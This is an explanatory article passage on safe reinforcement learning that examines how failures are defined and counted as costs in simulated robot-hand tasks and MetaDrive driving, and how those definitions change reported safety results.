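# Failure Counts as a Safety Measure in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Hands and Simulated Driving

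## What is safe reinforcement learning, and why count failures during training?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts toward actions that lead to higher scores. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go better than any human and to control complicated robots. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to do little harm while it learns, after it has learned, or both. Most of this research happens in simulators, and much of it measures harm by counting failures, such as how often a simulated hand drops an object or a simulated car crashes.

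### A hand learning to turn a pen

Farama's *Adroit Pen*, the manual page for a widely used simulated task, describes a good example for learning the vocabulary. A five-fingered robot hand starts with a pen in its palm and has to turn it to match a target orientation that the simulator picks at random.

At each small step of simulated time, the learner receives 45 numbers: the joint angles, the position and speed of the pen, and its distance from the target. These numbers describe the *state* of the hand and pen at that moment. The learner responds with an *action*, a set of 24 numbers that give the desired angle for each joint. The simulator then works out the physics and returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. In the pen task, the reward rises as the pen lines up with its target. The learner gets a bonus of 10 when the pen is close and 50 when it is very close, and loses 5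 when the pen has fallen out of the hand.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the learner uses to choose an action based on what it observes. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts with the pen in the palm and ends when the pen matches the target or time runs out. An episode's *return* is the sum of its rewards. Training runs thousands of episodes and changes only the policy, nudging it toward actions that led to high returns.

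At the start of training, the policy is close to random, so the hand often drops the pen. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated safety tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails early in training and could hit people nearby. A deeper problem is that the penalty for a dangerous movement arrives only after the movement. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the learner must therefore collect many dangerous samples before it can estimate which movements are dangerous.

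In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated hand on the pen task with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a well-known method designed to respect safety limits. The hand dropped the pen an average of about 6,667 times per training run. Each drop is a *failure*, an event that the simulator marks as unsafe. An episode that ends with the pen still in the hand but pointing the wrong way counts as an unfinished task, not a failure. *Safe exploration* means learning by trial and error while keeping down the number of failures during training.

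### A price on failures, or a limit on them

The pen task already discourages drops by deducting 5 from the reward, and a designer could raise that deduction. But the reward also includes bonuses, and it's hard to know in advance whether the deduction will outweigh them.

In a simplified example with two imaginary policies, each episode has one possible bonus of 50 and one possible drop. The bold policy earns the bonus in six episodes out of ten and drops the pen in the other four, while the careful policy earns the bonus in four out of ten and never drops the pen. With a deduction of 5 per drop, the bold policy averages 28 and the careful one 20, so training favours the bold one. The careful policy has the higher average only when the deduction exceeds 25. Nobody could have worked out that figure before training, because it depends on policies that didn't exist yet.

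Ray, Achiam and Amodei make this objection in general form in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. A designer who knows how much safety is needed still can't tell before training which penalty will produce it. The learner picks up unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. They add that a fixed penalty doesn't enforce safety during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy.

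Their alternative is to track unsafe events separately from the reward. At each time step, the simulator outputs a number called the *cost*, which is often 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a *cost limit*, the highest average cost per episode that the learner is allowed. OpenAI explained the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a cost limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

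The designer can't always skip the limit and start with the fine the procedure ends up at, because sometimes no single fine is enough to pick out the best policy. In the pen example, if the limit is an average of 0.1 drops per episode, the best mix of the two policies is to be bold in one episode out of four and careful in the rest. This mix averages exactly 0.1 drops and a bonus of 22.5, against 20 for being careful every time. No fixed fine makes this mix score higher than every alternative. Below 25 the bold policy scores highest, above 25 the careful one does, and at exactly 25 every mixture scores the same. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a mathematical blog post, establishes the general point with a two-state example in which the best policy has to randomise.

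Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, found the same problem in deep learning more broadly. In their small test problem, every fixed penalty either broke the limit or stayed further within it than necessary and performed worse. Their point about accountability also seems right. Lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, whereas anyone can see a change to a stated limit. They acknowledge that problems with limits can be hard to solve, that a limit that holds on the training data can fail on new data, and that a penalty may work well for a mere preference.

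The formal name for the version with a limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. In the form that Ray and colleagues used for their experiments, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

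Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is an episode that the policy produces, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $d$ is the cost limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many episodes. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost per episode is at most $d$. Many papers also apply a discount factor slightly below 1, so that later rewards and costs count less.

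Because the limit applies to an average, cars with very different chances of crashing can meet it. If the limit is one crash per episode, a car that crashes once in every episode meets it, and so does a car that crashes ten times in one episode out of ten and never in the other nine. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that many safety requirements in robotics concern the probability of any collision during an episode, and that a limit on average cost is not equivalent to that. A strict limit does give some protection. If each crash adds 1 to the cost, the chance of at least one crash can't exceed the average number of crashes, so a limit of 0.01 holds the chance to 1% or less. But Mani and colleagues used a limit of 1 for their driving task and 10 for their navigation tasks, and these limits don't constrain the chance of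 a crash, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Somebody also has to write the cost function, and critics argue that this only moves the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do still helps, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is assembling. That is a fair reply, but the count still omits any harm that nobody wrote into the cost function.

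### Failures during learning and failures afterwards

The CMDP formula puts a limit on a policy, but training produces a long sequence of policies, and the formula doesn't specify which of them must meet the limit. So people can use "safe" to mean either that few failures happen while the policy learns or that the finished policy rarely fails.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, adopt the stronger demand and write it as

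$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every } n=1,\dots,N ,$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy in training episode $n$ and $J_c$ is its expected cost. The weaker demand applies the limit to the final policy alone. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sorts methods along this line and puts CPO among those that break limits in training but aim to deliver a policy that respects them. It also recommends counting violations in both phases. In the experiments of *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), conventional methods, CPO included, broke the limit repeatedly, especially early in training.

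The safety of the final policy and safety during training can differ a lot within one run. Ray and colleagues tested several methods on 18 simulated navigation tasks and scaled the results so that an ordinary method with no safety limit scored 1. One method, which adjusts its penalty as training goes on, produced final policies that exceeded the limit by only 0.026, close to full compliance. Yet its cost per time step over training was 0.245, about a quarter of the ordinary method's. CPO did worse on both measures, exceeding the limit by 0.593 with a training cost of 0.646 per time step. The two measures are therefore related, at least across these few methods, but a method can produce a nearly compliant policy and still have many safety violations during training.

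Which kind matters depends on where the learning happens. When a physical machine does the learning, every failure happens in the real world, so *SafeAPT* (2022) requires every policy the robot tries to be safe, not just the best one. Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car, which a failure could have damaged, to reach a goal behind three tyres. They started with a cautious policy from a simulator, and their method returned control to it whenever the new policy threatened to exceed the safety budget. Over five runs with different *seeds* (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), the car roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the budget throughout.

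Some policies are instead trained in a simulator and deployed afterwards. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) treats early violations as inevitable and considers deploying the policy once it is trained. In this approach, the finished policy is what counts, along with the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and in the physical world. Tangri and Calliess (2026) warn in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that a policy that meets its limit in simulation can violate it in the real setting.

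Ray and colleagues knew that simulated failures are usually no cause for concern. They wanted researchers to count them anyway, because they expected training to move into the real world for problems too complex to simulate well, especially those involving people. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated this expectation almost unchanged in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a later benchmark. The move has been slow. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess wrote that developers of high-stakes systems rarely train policies in the settings where they will use them.

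### What a simulated failure could stand for

Failure counts for hands and cars come from two kinds of simulator. A hand simulator computes joints, contacts and the motion of an object between the fingers. The pen task runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics. Ji and colleagues built other hand tasks on Isaac Gym, which runs many copies of a scene at once on graphics processors. In these tasks, two hands deal with a falling ball. A driving simulator such as MetaDrive puts a car on a road among other traffic, and the learner has to reach a destination. Both kinds of simulator undo any damage when they reset for the next episode, returning the pen to the palm and the car to the road.

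A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so a count of simulated training failures is useful only as a proxy for something else. There are three serious candidates for what that could be.

It could stand for the damage that the same learning would do on hardware. On this reading, 6,667 simulated drops are a forecast of what a physical hand would go through if it learned the task from scratch. But damage depends on more than frequency. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) bounds the expected damage from a policy by

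$$p_u(\pi)\, d_{\max}(\pi) ,$$

the probability that the policy violates the safety constraint times the most damage it can do when that happens. A failure count bears on the probability and leaves out the damage. A dropped pen is a nuisance and a car crash can kill, though each may add 1 to its own tally. The forecast also assumes that somebody would let a physical machine start from random behaviour, which is exactly what Wendl and colleagues took care to avoid.

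A more modest reading uses the failure count to compare learning methods. If two methods get the same task and the same amount of practice, the one with fewer failures has apparently needed fewer mistakes to learn what is dangerous. This comparison doesn't require a physical robot, but it does require the ranking to carry over to other tasks. It also has to account for methods that avoid failure by doing very little, since a robot hand that barely moves will seldom drop a pen but won't turn it either. Mani and colleagues trained a learner to cross a small grid-world island without stepping into the water, and early penalties left it moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It stayed out of the water but seldom reached the goal. A low failure count is therefore hard to interpret without the return or the *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the learner completes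 the task.

The claim that few failures in training mean a safe final policy needs more support than any other reading of the count. The count includes failures by early policies that nobody will ever deploy, and two runs can have the same total even if failures stopped halfway through one and continued at a steady rate to the end of the other. A researcher can also measure how often the finished policy fails in the simulator by freezing it and running a few thousand test episodes, which takes little compute. The training count is therefore useful as evidence about the finished policy only if it provides information that those test episodes don't, such as a hint about how the policy will behave outside the simulator.

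## What counts as a failure for a simulated robot hand?

A simulator can only count failures that it can detect, so researchers have to define "unsafe" as a test on positions, angles or contacts. For robot hands, these tests vary widely. In one task, a failure means that a pen has fallen to the floor. In another, it means that the forefinger leans more than 10 degrees to the side, and in a third, that a wooden block has shifted by a tenth of a millimetre.

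### A dropped pen

In the pen task, Farama defines a drop as the pen's height falling below 0.075, which is 7.5 centimetres, since the simulator measures positions in metres. The target floats at 25 centimetres. The base of the hand is fixed, so the hand can't move to pick up a fallen pen.

In Farama's manual, a drop affects only the reward. The manual also describes a second version of the task, in which the learner gets 10 for success and loses 0.1 otherwise, with no separate penalty for drops. Mani and colleagues add a cost when the pen falls on the ground. They reason that the cost of an episode can never exceed 1 because the hand can't recover from a drop.

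The count stays at one failure per episode only if the episode ends when the pen falls or the simulator counts only the first step after the fall. A fallen pen stays on the floor, so a simulator that counted a failure at every step it spent there could record 100 or more in a single episode. Farama lists success and running out of time as the ways an episode can end, but not a drop. The time limit also varies. The manual gives the default as 200 steps in one place and 50 in another. Among published datasets of recorded pen episodes, Farama Foundation's *expert v2* has a limit of 200 steps and its *human v2* has a limit of 100.

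These details can greatly change a failure count. Suppose a policy always drops the pen after 20 steps. If the drop ends the episode, the policy drops the pen 50 times in 1,000 steps of training. If every episode continues to 200 steps, the same policy drops it 5 times. The 6,667 drops per run that Mani and colleagues found for CPO can therefore be compared with their figures for other methods, but not with counts from setups that end episodes differently.

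An advantage of the cap is that the cost limit also limits the chance of a failure. Each episode's cost is either 0 or 1, so the average cost per episode is the share of episodes with a drop (leaving discounting aside). Mani and colleagues used a limit of 0.1, or one drop in ten episodes. With a stricter limit of 0, the policies learned nothing about the task, and with 0.01, CPO learned to keep the hand still.

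However, the rule is a crude measure of harm. A pen that slips off a fingertip and a pen flung across the room each count as one failure. The rule makes most sense as a stand-in for dropping something breakable, and it doesn't account for how hard the fingers squeeze or whether anyone is standing nearby. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that they don't consider degrees of safety.

### A forefinger outside its range

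Other hand tasks assign a cost at every time step. In those Ji and colleagues built for Safety-Gymnasium, two Shadow Hands (a commercial five-fingered model also used in the pen task) face each other, palms up. A ball falls near the right hand, which must throw it to the left hand because neither base can move. If the ball ends up on the floor, the hands have not finished the task, but the simulator records no failure, and the cost depends only on the forefinger.

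There are two versions of the rule. In Safety-Gymnasium's *ShadowHandOverSafeJoint(Multi-Agent)*, the cost is 1 at any step when joint 4 of the forefinger, which swings the finger sideways, is outside the range from −10° to 10°. The joint can physically move from −20° to 20°. Safety-Gymnasium's *ShadowHandOverSafeFinger* keeps this restriction and adds two more. Joints 2 and 3, which bend the finger at its middle and its base, can move from 0° to 90° but must stay between 22.5° and 67.5°. With $\theta_2$, $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$ for the three angles, the cost at step $t$ is

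$$c_t=\mathbb{I}\big(\theta_2\notin[22.5^\circ,67.5^\circ]\ \text{or}\ \theta_3\notin[22.5^\circ,67.5^\circ]\ \text{or}\ \theta_4\notin[-10^\circ,10^\circ]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. One joint out of range costs as much as three, and half a degree too far costs as much as ten. An episode's cost is the number of steps during which the forefinger was out of range, so it can reach the length of the episode, whereas the pen task stops at 1.

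The nearest real harm is a worn or damaged hand, but these angles probably don't mark the point where damage begins. The permitted range is always exactly the middle half of the joint's full range, which suggests it was chosen for convenience rather than measured. A fully straight or fully curled forefinger breaks the Safety Finger rule.

An engineer with a real hand could also prevent most of the violations without training the learner to avoid them. The learner's actions are target angles for the joints, so it would be easier to block any command outside the permitted range, though momentum or the impact of the ball might still push the finger out a little. The forefinger rules are more useful for comparing algorithms on a problem with many joints than for learning how to keep a hand in good condition.

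### Walls, bottles, blocks and a chair

*ReDMan* (Geng, Ji and colleagues, 2025), first released as *TrustDeHands*, includes the same forefinger rules in a larger set of more than ten hand tasks. The platform lets researchers swap in different hands and arms.

Geng and colleagues divide their safety rules into constraints on the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and motor strength, and constraints on the environment's state, which cover what the robot does to the things around it. Four of the ten tasks belong to the first class. These are Safety Joint and Safety Finger, each in the Hand Over task and in a variant called Catch Over2Underarm, in which an upright hand throws to a hand with its palm up. The other six tasks belong to the second class.

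| Task | What adds cost | Nearest real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hand Over Wall | The ball hits a wall instead of going through the hole in it | Damage to whatever a thrown object hits |
| Pick Bottles | A hand, or a bottle it is holding, touches one of the other bottles | A broken bottle |
| Jenga | The other blocks move more than 0.01 cm | A collapsed stack |
| Clean House | The broom touches a chair and moves it | Damaged furniture |
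| Grasp | The finger joints exert excessive force | A worn hand or a crushed object |
| Reorientation | The finger joints exert excessive force on the object | A crushed object, such as an egg |

The first four rules are yes-or-no tests that give a cost of 1 or 0, and most of them trigger well before anything breaks. In Pick Bottles, five bottles stand close together in a row and the hands have to lift two of them, so a light brush against a neighbouring bottle is enough to trigger the test. This is a reasonable way to catch near misses, but the cost at a given step is the same whether the hand grazed a bottle or smashed it.

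Some of the rules are also less exact than they look. In Jenga, the hands have to remove one block out of 16, and Geng and colleagues define the cost as 1 if "all blocks" move more than 0.01 cm. Taken literally, this definition would give a cost of 0 to a hand that knocked over most of the tower, as long as one block stayed in place. They presumably mean any block other than the target. They give no threshold for excessive force in Grasp and Reorientation, so other researchers couldn't rebuild those tests from the written rules alone. Grasp is also an odd fit for its class, because the force at the robot's own joints is part of the robot's state.

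The division into classes is still useful because the two kinds of constraint require different knowledge. A robot can check its joint angles by comparing readings from its own sensors with a fixed range, but to avoid toppling a bottle, it has to predict what will happen when its knuckle passes close to the glass. Geng and colleagues suggest that conventional controllers, which plan ahead with a model of the physics, handle the first kind better, and that learned policies do well with the second. That seems plausible, but their reported experiments don't include a conventional controller.

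No task in either class contains a person, so a low cost doesn't show that a policy would be safe around people. Geng and colleagues mention harm to people as a reason to care about surroundings, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully covered constraints involving humans. If somebody put a hand between the two robot hands in Safety Finger, a policy could strike it at full speed and incur no cost, provided the robot's forefinger stayed half bent.

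### Eight algorithms on the forefinger tasks

Geng and colleagues tested eight training algorithms on the four forefinger tasks. All eight aim to keep the average cost per episode within a limit, which was 40 for the Finger tasks and 30 for the Joint tasks. A policy can therefore meet its limit with the forefinger out of range for 30 or 40 steps in every episode. The results for Hand Over were as follows.

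| Algorithm | Finger: return | Finger: cost (limit 40) | Joint: return | Joint: cost (limit 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.57 | 32.41 | 6.18 | 29.54 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.62 | 36.02 | 3.83 | 10.77 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.40 | 27.69 | 22.44 | 71.15 |
| P3O | 21.93 | 40.54 | 21.90 | 31.34 |
| PCPO | 3.08 | 70.15 | 3.08 | 70.15 |
| FOCOPS | 13.89 | 39.68 | 19.79 | 33.45 |
| CPPO-PID | 3.63 | 29.41 | 5.21 | 28.54 |
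| IPO | 3.12 | 69.23 | 3.01 | 69.21 |

PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty on cost to PPO, a standard method with no safety limit. The penalty rises while the cost is over the limit. On Hand Over Finger, PPO-Lagrangian stayed well within the limit and had the best return of any algorithm that did so. On Hand Over Joint, its cost was 71.15, more than twice the limit.

These results are strange because the Joint rule is more lenient than the Finger rule. The hands, ball and reward are the same in both tasks, and every step that breaks the Joint rule also breaks the Finger rule. The policy that PPO-Lagrangian learned on the Finger task had its forefinger out of range for about 28 steps per episode, so joint 4 can't have been out of range for more than that. That policy would have met the Joint limit of 30, with a return of 17.4, yet the same algorithm didn't learn a policy within the limit when trained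 on the Joint task. The cost of 71.15 is therefore evidence about how the training went, not about how many violations are needed to throw a ball well. Geng and colleagues found that methods with adjustable penalties of this kind are unstable and depend heavily on the penalty's starting value and the size of each adjustment.

PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the cost limit on both Catch Over2Underarm tasks, with costs of 65.56 against a limit of 40 and 64.39 against a limit of 30, which suggests that its failure on Hand Over Joint was not due to chance. It met the limit on only one task out of four. CPO was the only algorithm to meet all four limits. Its return was good on one task (21.63, against 25.5 for PPO-Lagrangian) and between 2.68 and 6.18 on the rest. Three other algorithms reduced the cost to between 3 and 5 on Catch Over2Underarm Finger, but their returns were about 0.3, which means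 that they had learned almost nothing about the task.

How to rank such results depends on how seriously one takes the limit. Geng and colleagues rank any policy that meets it above any policy that doesn't, and compare returns only among those that do. By that standard CPO wins on Hand Over Joint with a return of 6.18, while P3O loses despite a return of 21.90, because its forefinger was out of range for an average of 1.34 steps more than the limit allows. That ranking would be right if the limit marked the point where a tendon snaps, but it seems harsh when the limit is a round number that the designers picked.

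The second decimal of these costs is also doubtful. Geng and colleagues give margins of error mostly between 0.01 and 0.05, which are too small to be believable as the variation between training runs with different seeds. By comparison, the margin on CPO's 6,667 dropped pens was 363. PCPO also has the same return and the same cost in both Hand Over tasks, which would be unlikely under two different rules.

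### Where care helped with the task

Geng and colleagues also trained PPO and four constrained algorithms on the six tasks about surroundings, with three trials and 100 million training steps. PPO received no information about cost. PPO-Lagrangian did best overall, and in Pick Bottles it kept its cost within the limit and picked up the bottles much better than PPO. They report the same for Jenga, but a few lines earlier they say the two algorithms performed similarly there. Since they present these results as learning curves without a table of figures, the Pick Bottles result is safer to rely on.

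Their explanation is that disturbing the neighbours makes the task itself harder. In Jenga, learning to leave the other blocks alone also makes it easier for a policy to pull out the target block.

This explanation is incomplete, because a cost limit only rules policies out and can't raise the highest possible return. If a careful policy had a higher return than the one PPO found, PPO could have learned the careful policy too, but didn't. So the cost must have helped with learning, and the reward functions suggest how. In Pick Bottles, the reward depends on how high the two target bottles are and how close the hands are to the bottles' caps. In Jenga, it depends on how far out the target block has come and how close a finger is to it. Neither reward includes the neighbouring objects. With reward alone, a jolted tower affects the learning signal only later and indirectly, when the target becomes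 harder to move. A cost gives a signal at the step when the hand nudges the wrong block.

This benefit should appear only where the failure also hinders the task, as it does with the bottles and blocks. A half-bent forefinger has no obvious connection with throwing a ball, and the results fit that. On Hand Over Joint, every policy that met the limit had a return below 7, while three of those that broke it had returns between 19 and 23. The Jenga and bottle results therefore don't show that safety limits generally make robots better at their tasks. A designer could perhaps have got the same improvement by accounting for the neighbouring bottles in the reward.

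### From yes or no to how much

*MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes what counts as a failure on the same tasks. It replaces ReDMan's yes-or-no costs with costs graded by the severity of the violation, and sets two limits instead of one. The total cost of an episode may average at most 35, and the worst single step may cost at most 1.

The second limit is there because an episode can include a short, severe violation and still have a low total cost. In one imaginary episode, the finger is slightly out of range for 70 steps at a cost of 0.4 each, for a total of 28. In another, it is far out of range for 5 steps at a cost of 5 each, for a total of 25. The second episode has the lower total but is more likely to damage the hand. Both totals are within the limit of 35, so only the limit on the worst step counts the second episode as a failure.

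Most training methods for constrained problems work with sums, so Zhou and colleagues needed a way to write "the worst step" as a sum. They keep a running record $M_t$ of the highest cost so far in the episode, starting at 0, and at each step compute how much the new cost $c_t$ exceeds that record:

$$D_t=\max\{c_t-M_t,\,0\},\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t .$$

If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increments $D_t$ are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the episode. The learner can limit this sum the same way it limits total cost. Formally, the limit still applies to an average over episodes, so a few episodes could go well beyond it. To guard against that, the training procedure adjusts its safety correction using the 95th percentile of the episodes' highest costs rather than their mean.

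This second limit would be pointless with ReDMan's original costs, which never exceed 1, but it had an effect with graded costs. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their method with only the limit on the total. On the Joint and Finger tasks, this version kept the total under control but had more violations at individual steps than the full method, because a brief violation adds little to the total. The version with only the limit on the worst step learned more slowly and less steadily.

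An overlapping team, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, also used graded costs on four of these tasks, with an episode limit of 30. Their learner keeps track of how much of that allowance is left. At step $t$ the remaining budget is

$$b_t=d-\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\gamma^j c_j ,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the learner chooses between an action from an older policy and one from the policy it is training, it compares the expected future cost of each with $b_t$. A sideways swing of the finger that is acceptable early in the episode may no longer be acceptable once most of the budget is gone.

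A budget like this works only if failures use it up gradually. In the pen task, none of it is used until the pen is on the floor, when it's too late to prevent the failure. Mani and colleagues suggest this is probably why SauteRL, an existing method that adds the remaining budget to what the policy observes, did poorly. It dropped the pen about 9,100 times per run, against 6,667 for CPO, though it kept costs lowest in their navigation tasks. So the definition of failure affects which algorithm looks safest, as well as how many failures are counted.

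Yes-or-no costs are still useful alongside graded ones. *CRAX* (2026), a broader benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses both: a collision with a solid obstacle has a yes-or-no cost, while the cost of entering a hazardous region can increase the farther in the robot goes. A graded cost contains more information, but whoever chooses the scale has to decide how many small excursions are as bad as one large one. Grading also makes results harder to compare. A cost of 35 on ReDMan's Joint task means that the forefinger was out of range for 35 steps, but in the version by Zhou and colleagues it could come from a few bad steps or many mild ones.

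## What counts as a failure for a simulated car?

A crash is the obvious failure in driving, but a simulator also needs rules for what counts as a crash, how much cost to record for it, and whether the drive continues afterwards. Even researchers who use the same simulator, MetaDrive, disagree about these rules, and their choices can change a car's recorded cost severalfold even if it drives the same way.

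### How MetaDrive builds a drive

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator designed to produce an unlimited number of different drives. It assembles each map from blocks: straight roads, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and four-way intersections. The program picks a block type at random, randomises details such as the curvature, and rotates the block to join a free end of the existing road. If the new block would cross an existing road, the program discards it and tries another. After too many failed tries, it also removes the previous block and continues from there. It stops when the map has the requested number of blocks.

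The other cars follow fixed rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops, so they react to the learner's car. According to *Environments*, a page of the MetaDrive simulator's manual, they stand still by default until the learner's car comes near, which makes encounters more likely. Ten sample maps had an average of 8 other vehicles at the default traffic setting and 43.4 at a setting five times as high. For the safety task, the simulator also scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles on the road. One sample map had 12 such objects at a low setting and 27 at the highest.

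In the standard setup, the policy receives 240 distance readings, like those from a laser scanner, rather than a camera image. Each reading gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres. The policy also receives the car's steering, heading, speed and distance from the road's edges, and the relative positions of checkpoints spaced about 50 metres apart along the route. It controls the steering, acceleration and braking. The reward is about 1 per metre of progress, plus up to 0.1 per step for speed and 10 for reaching the destination.

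### A crash that doesn't end the drive

In MetaDrive's ordinary task, an episode ends when the car hits another vehicle or an obstacle, leaves the road, arrives, or runs out of time. Li and colleagues changed this for their safe-exploration task. A collision no longer ends the episode, and every time step of contact adds 1 to the cost:

$$c_t=\mathbb{I}(\text{at step } t \text{ the car is in contact with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building}).$$

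MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, another page of the manual, gives two reasons for not ending the episode when the car hits a vehicle or object. The designers wanted to study driving in extremely dangerous conditions, and ending episodes too often would make training too hard. Leaving the road still ends the episode by default.

A time step lasts a tenth of a second by default. Scraping along the side of another car for three seconds therefore adds 30 to the cost, while a head-on collision at 80 km/h adds 1 if the cars bounce apart within a tenth of a second. The cost measures how long the car was in contact with something, so it is a poor guide to the number or severity of crashes. The manual suggests counting the cars the learner hit by adding up the steps with a vehicle crash, but that works only if each contact lasts a single step.

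As in the pen task, the rule for ending an episode changes what a total means. Suppose a policy always hits another car after 100 steps, stays in contact for 5 steps, and would then drive on without another crash until step 500. If the crash ends the episode, 10,000 steps of training contain 100 episodes and 100 crashes, for a total cost of 100. If the drive continues, the same 10,000 steps contain only 20 episodes and 20 crashes. Each crash then adds 5 to the total, one for each step of contact, so the total is again 100 even though the car crashed a fifth as often.

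Letting episodes continue after a crash also changes what the learner practises. Four fifths of this policy's practice then comes after step 100, including practice at recovering from a collision, whereas it would get none beyond that step if crashes ended episodes. This helps training, because a learner that crashes early on every road would otherwise see little of the roundabouts and intersections farther along.

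The change has two drawbacks. First, the average cost no longer equals the share of episodes with a failure, as it did with dropped pens, because one crash can now add far more than 1 to the cost. Second, MetaDrive counts an episode as a success if the car arrives, so a car that sideswipes three others on the way can still succeed. A real car that hit a crash barrier at speed often couldn't finish the trip.

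Ending the episode also punishes the learner, because it loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the road. In Li and colleagues' reward formula, a crash also deducts 5, but only when it ends the episode. Crashes don't end the episode in the safety task, so they barely change the reward, and only the cost discourages them. For generated roads, however, the code in MetaDrive's manual sets the reward to −5 at any step when the car is touching another vehicle, whether or not the episode ends. An experiment that used this code without changing the penalty would discourage crashes through both the reward and the cost.

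### One simulator, several costs

The manual's cost function also differs from the published rule. It assigns a cost of 1 for leaving the road, hitting a vehicle or hitting an object, up to a total of 1 per step, and it doesn't mention sidewalks or buildings. The manual lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the function it prints for generated roads doesn't apply it. This makes no difference on those roads, since they have no pedestrians.

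In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) assign a cost of 1 if the car collides or leaves the road. Mani and colleagues mention only collisions. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) replay recorded city traffic in MetaDrive. They assign a cost of 2 for colliding with a vehicle or pedestrian and another 2 for leaving the road, so a car that does both in the same step receives a cost of 4.

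The table applies each definition to the same imaginary drive. The car scrapes another vehicle for five steps, drives on, and later runs off the road without hitting anything.

| Definition | What adds cost | Cost of this drive |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1 per step of contact with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building | 5 |
| MetaDrive's manual | 1 per step for leaving the road or hitting a vehicle or object | 6 |
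| Huang and colleagues | 1 per step for colliding or leaving the road | 6 |
| Mani and colleagues | A cost for each collision | 5, or 1 if a whole collision counts once |
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | 2 per step for a collision, plus 2 for leaving the road | 12 |

These figures assume that the drive continues after the scrape. If it ended at the first contact, the cost under Keswani and Bhattacharyya's definition would fall from 12 to 2. The definition also affects how much contact a cost limit of 1 allows. If each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, the limit allows an average of a tenth of a second of contact per drive. If each step adds 2, it allows half as much.

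Two papers with identical cost functions could report very different costs because they may use different roads and amounts of traffic. A car has more to hit among 43 vehicles than among 8, and more chances to hit something on a longer route. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same road, whereas Li and colleagues tested on maps that the learner hadn't seen. Both tried PPO with *reward shaping*, which subtracts the cost from the reward. Its average cost per episode was 3.33 in Li and colleagues' tests and 14.1 in Huang and colleagues'. However, the car with the higher cost also reached its destination far more often, in 72% of drives compared with 21%. The difference in cost therefore doesn't show which car drove more safely, and the two setups differ in too many ways to tell what caused it.

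Papers also add up cost over different periods. For CPO, Mani and colleagues report a total cost of 2,715 over a training run, while Li and colleagues report 1.71 per test episode. Dividing the total by the number of training episodes would make both figures per-episode, but only the training figure would include crashes by early policies.

For these reasons, the most reliable comparisons are between methods in the same paper, where the roads, traffic and cost function are the same for all of them.

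### The safe-exploration results

Li and colleagues made such a comparison in their safety task. They trained five reinforcement learning methods for 500,000 steps each, about 14 hours of driving at the default step length. For the methods with a cost limit, the limit was 1 per episode. They ran every experiment with five seeds and tested the finished policies on unseen maps. The work appeared in a journal in 2022, so its figures are best read as an early baseline.

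The five methods are CPO, two versions of PPO, and two versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. In each pair, one version uses reward shaping and the other uses an adjustable Lagrangian penalty, as in the hand tasks.

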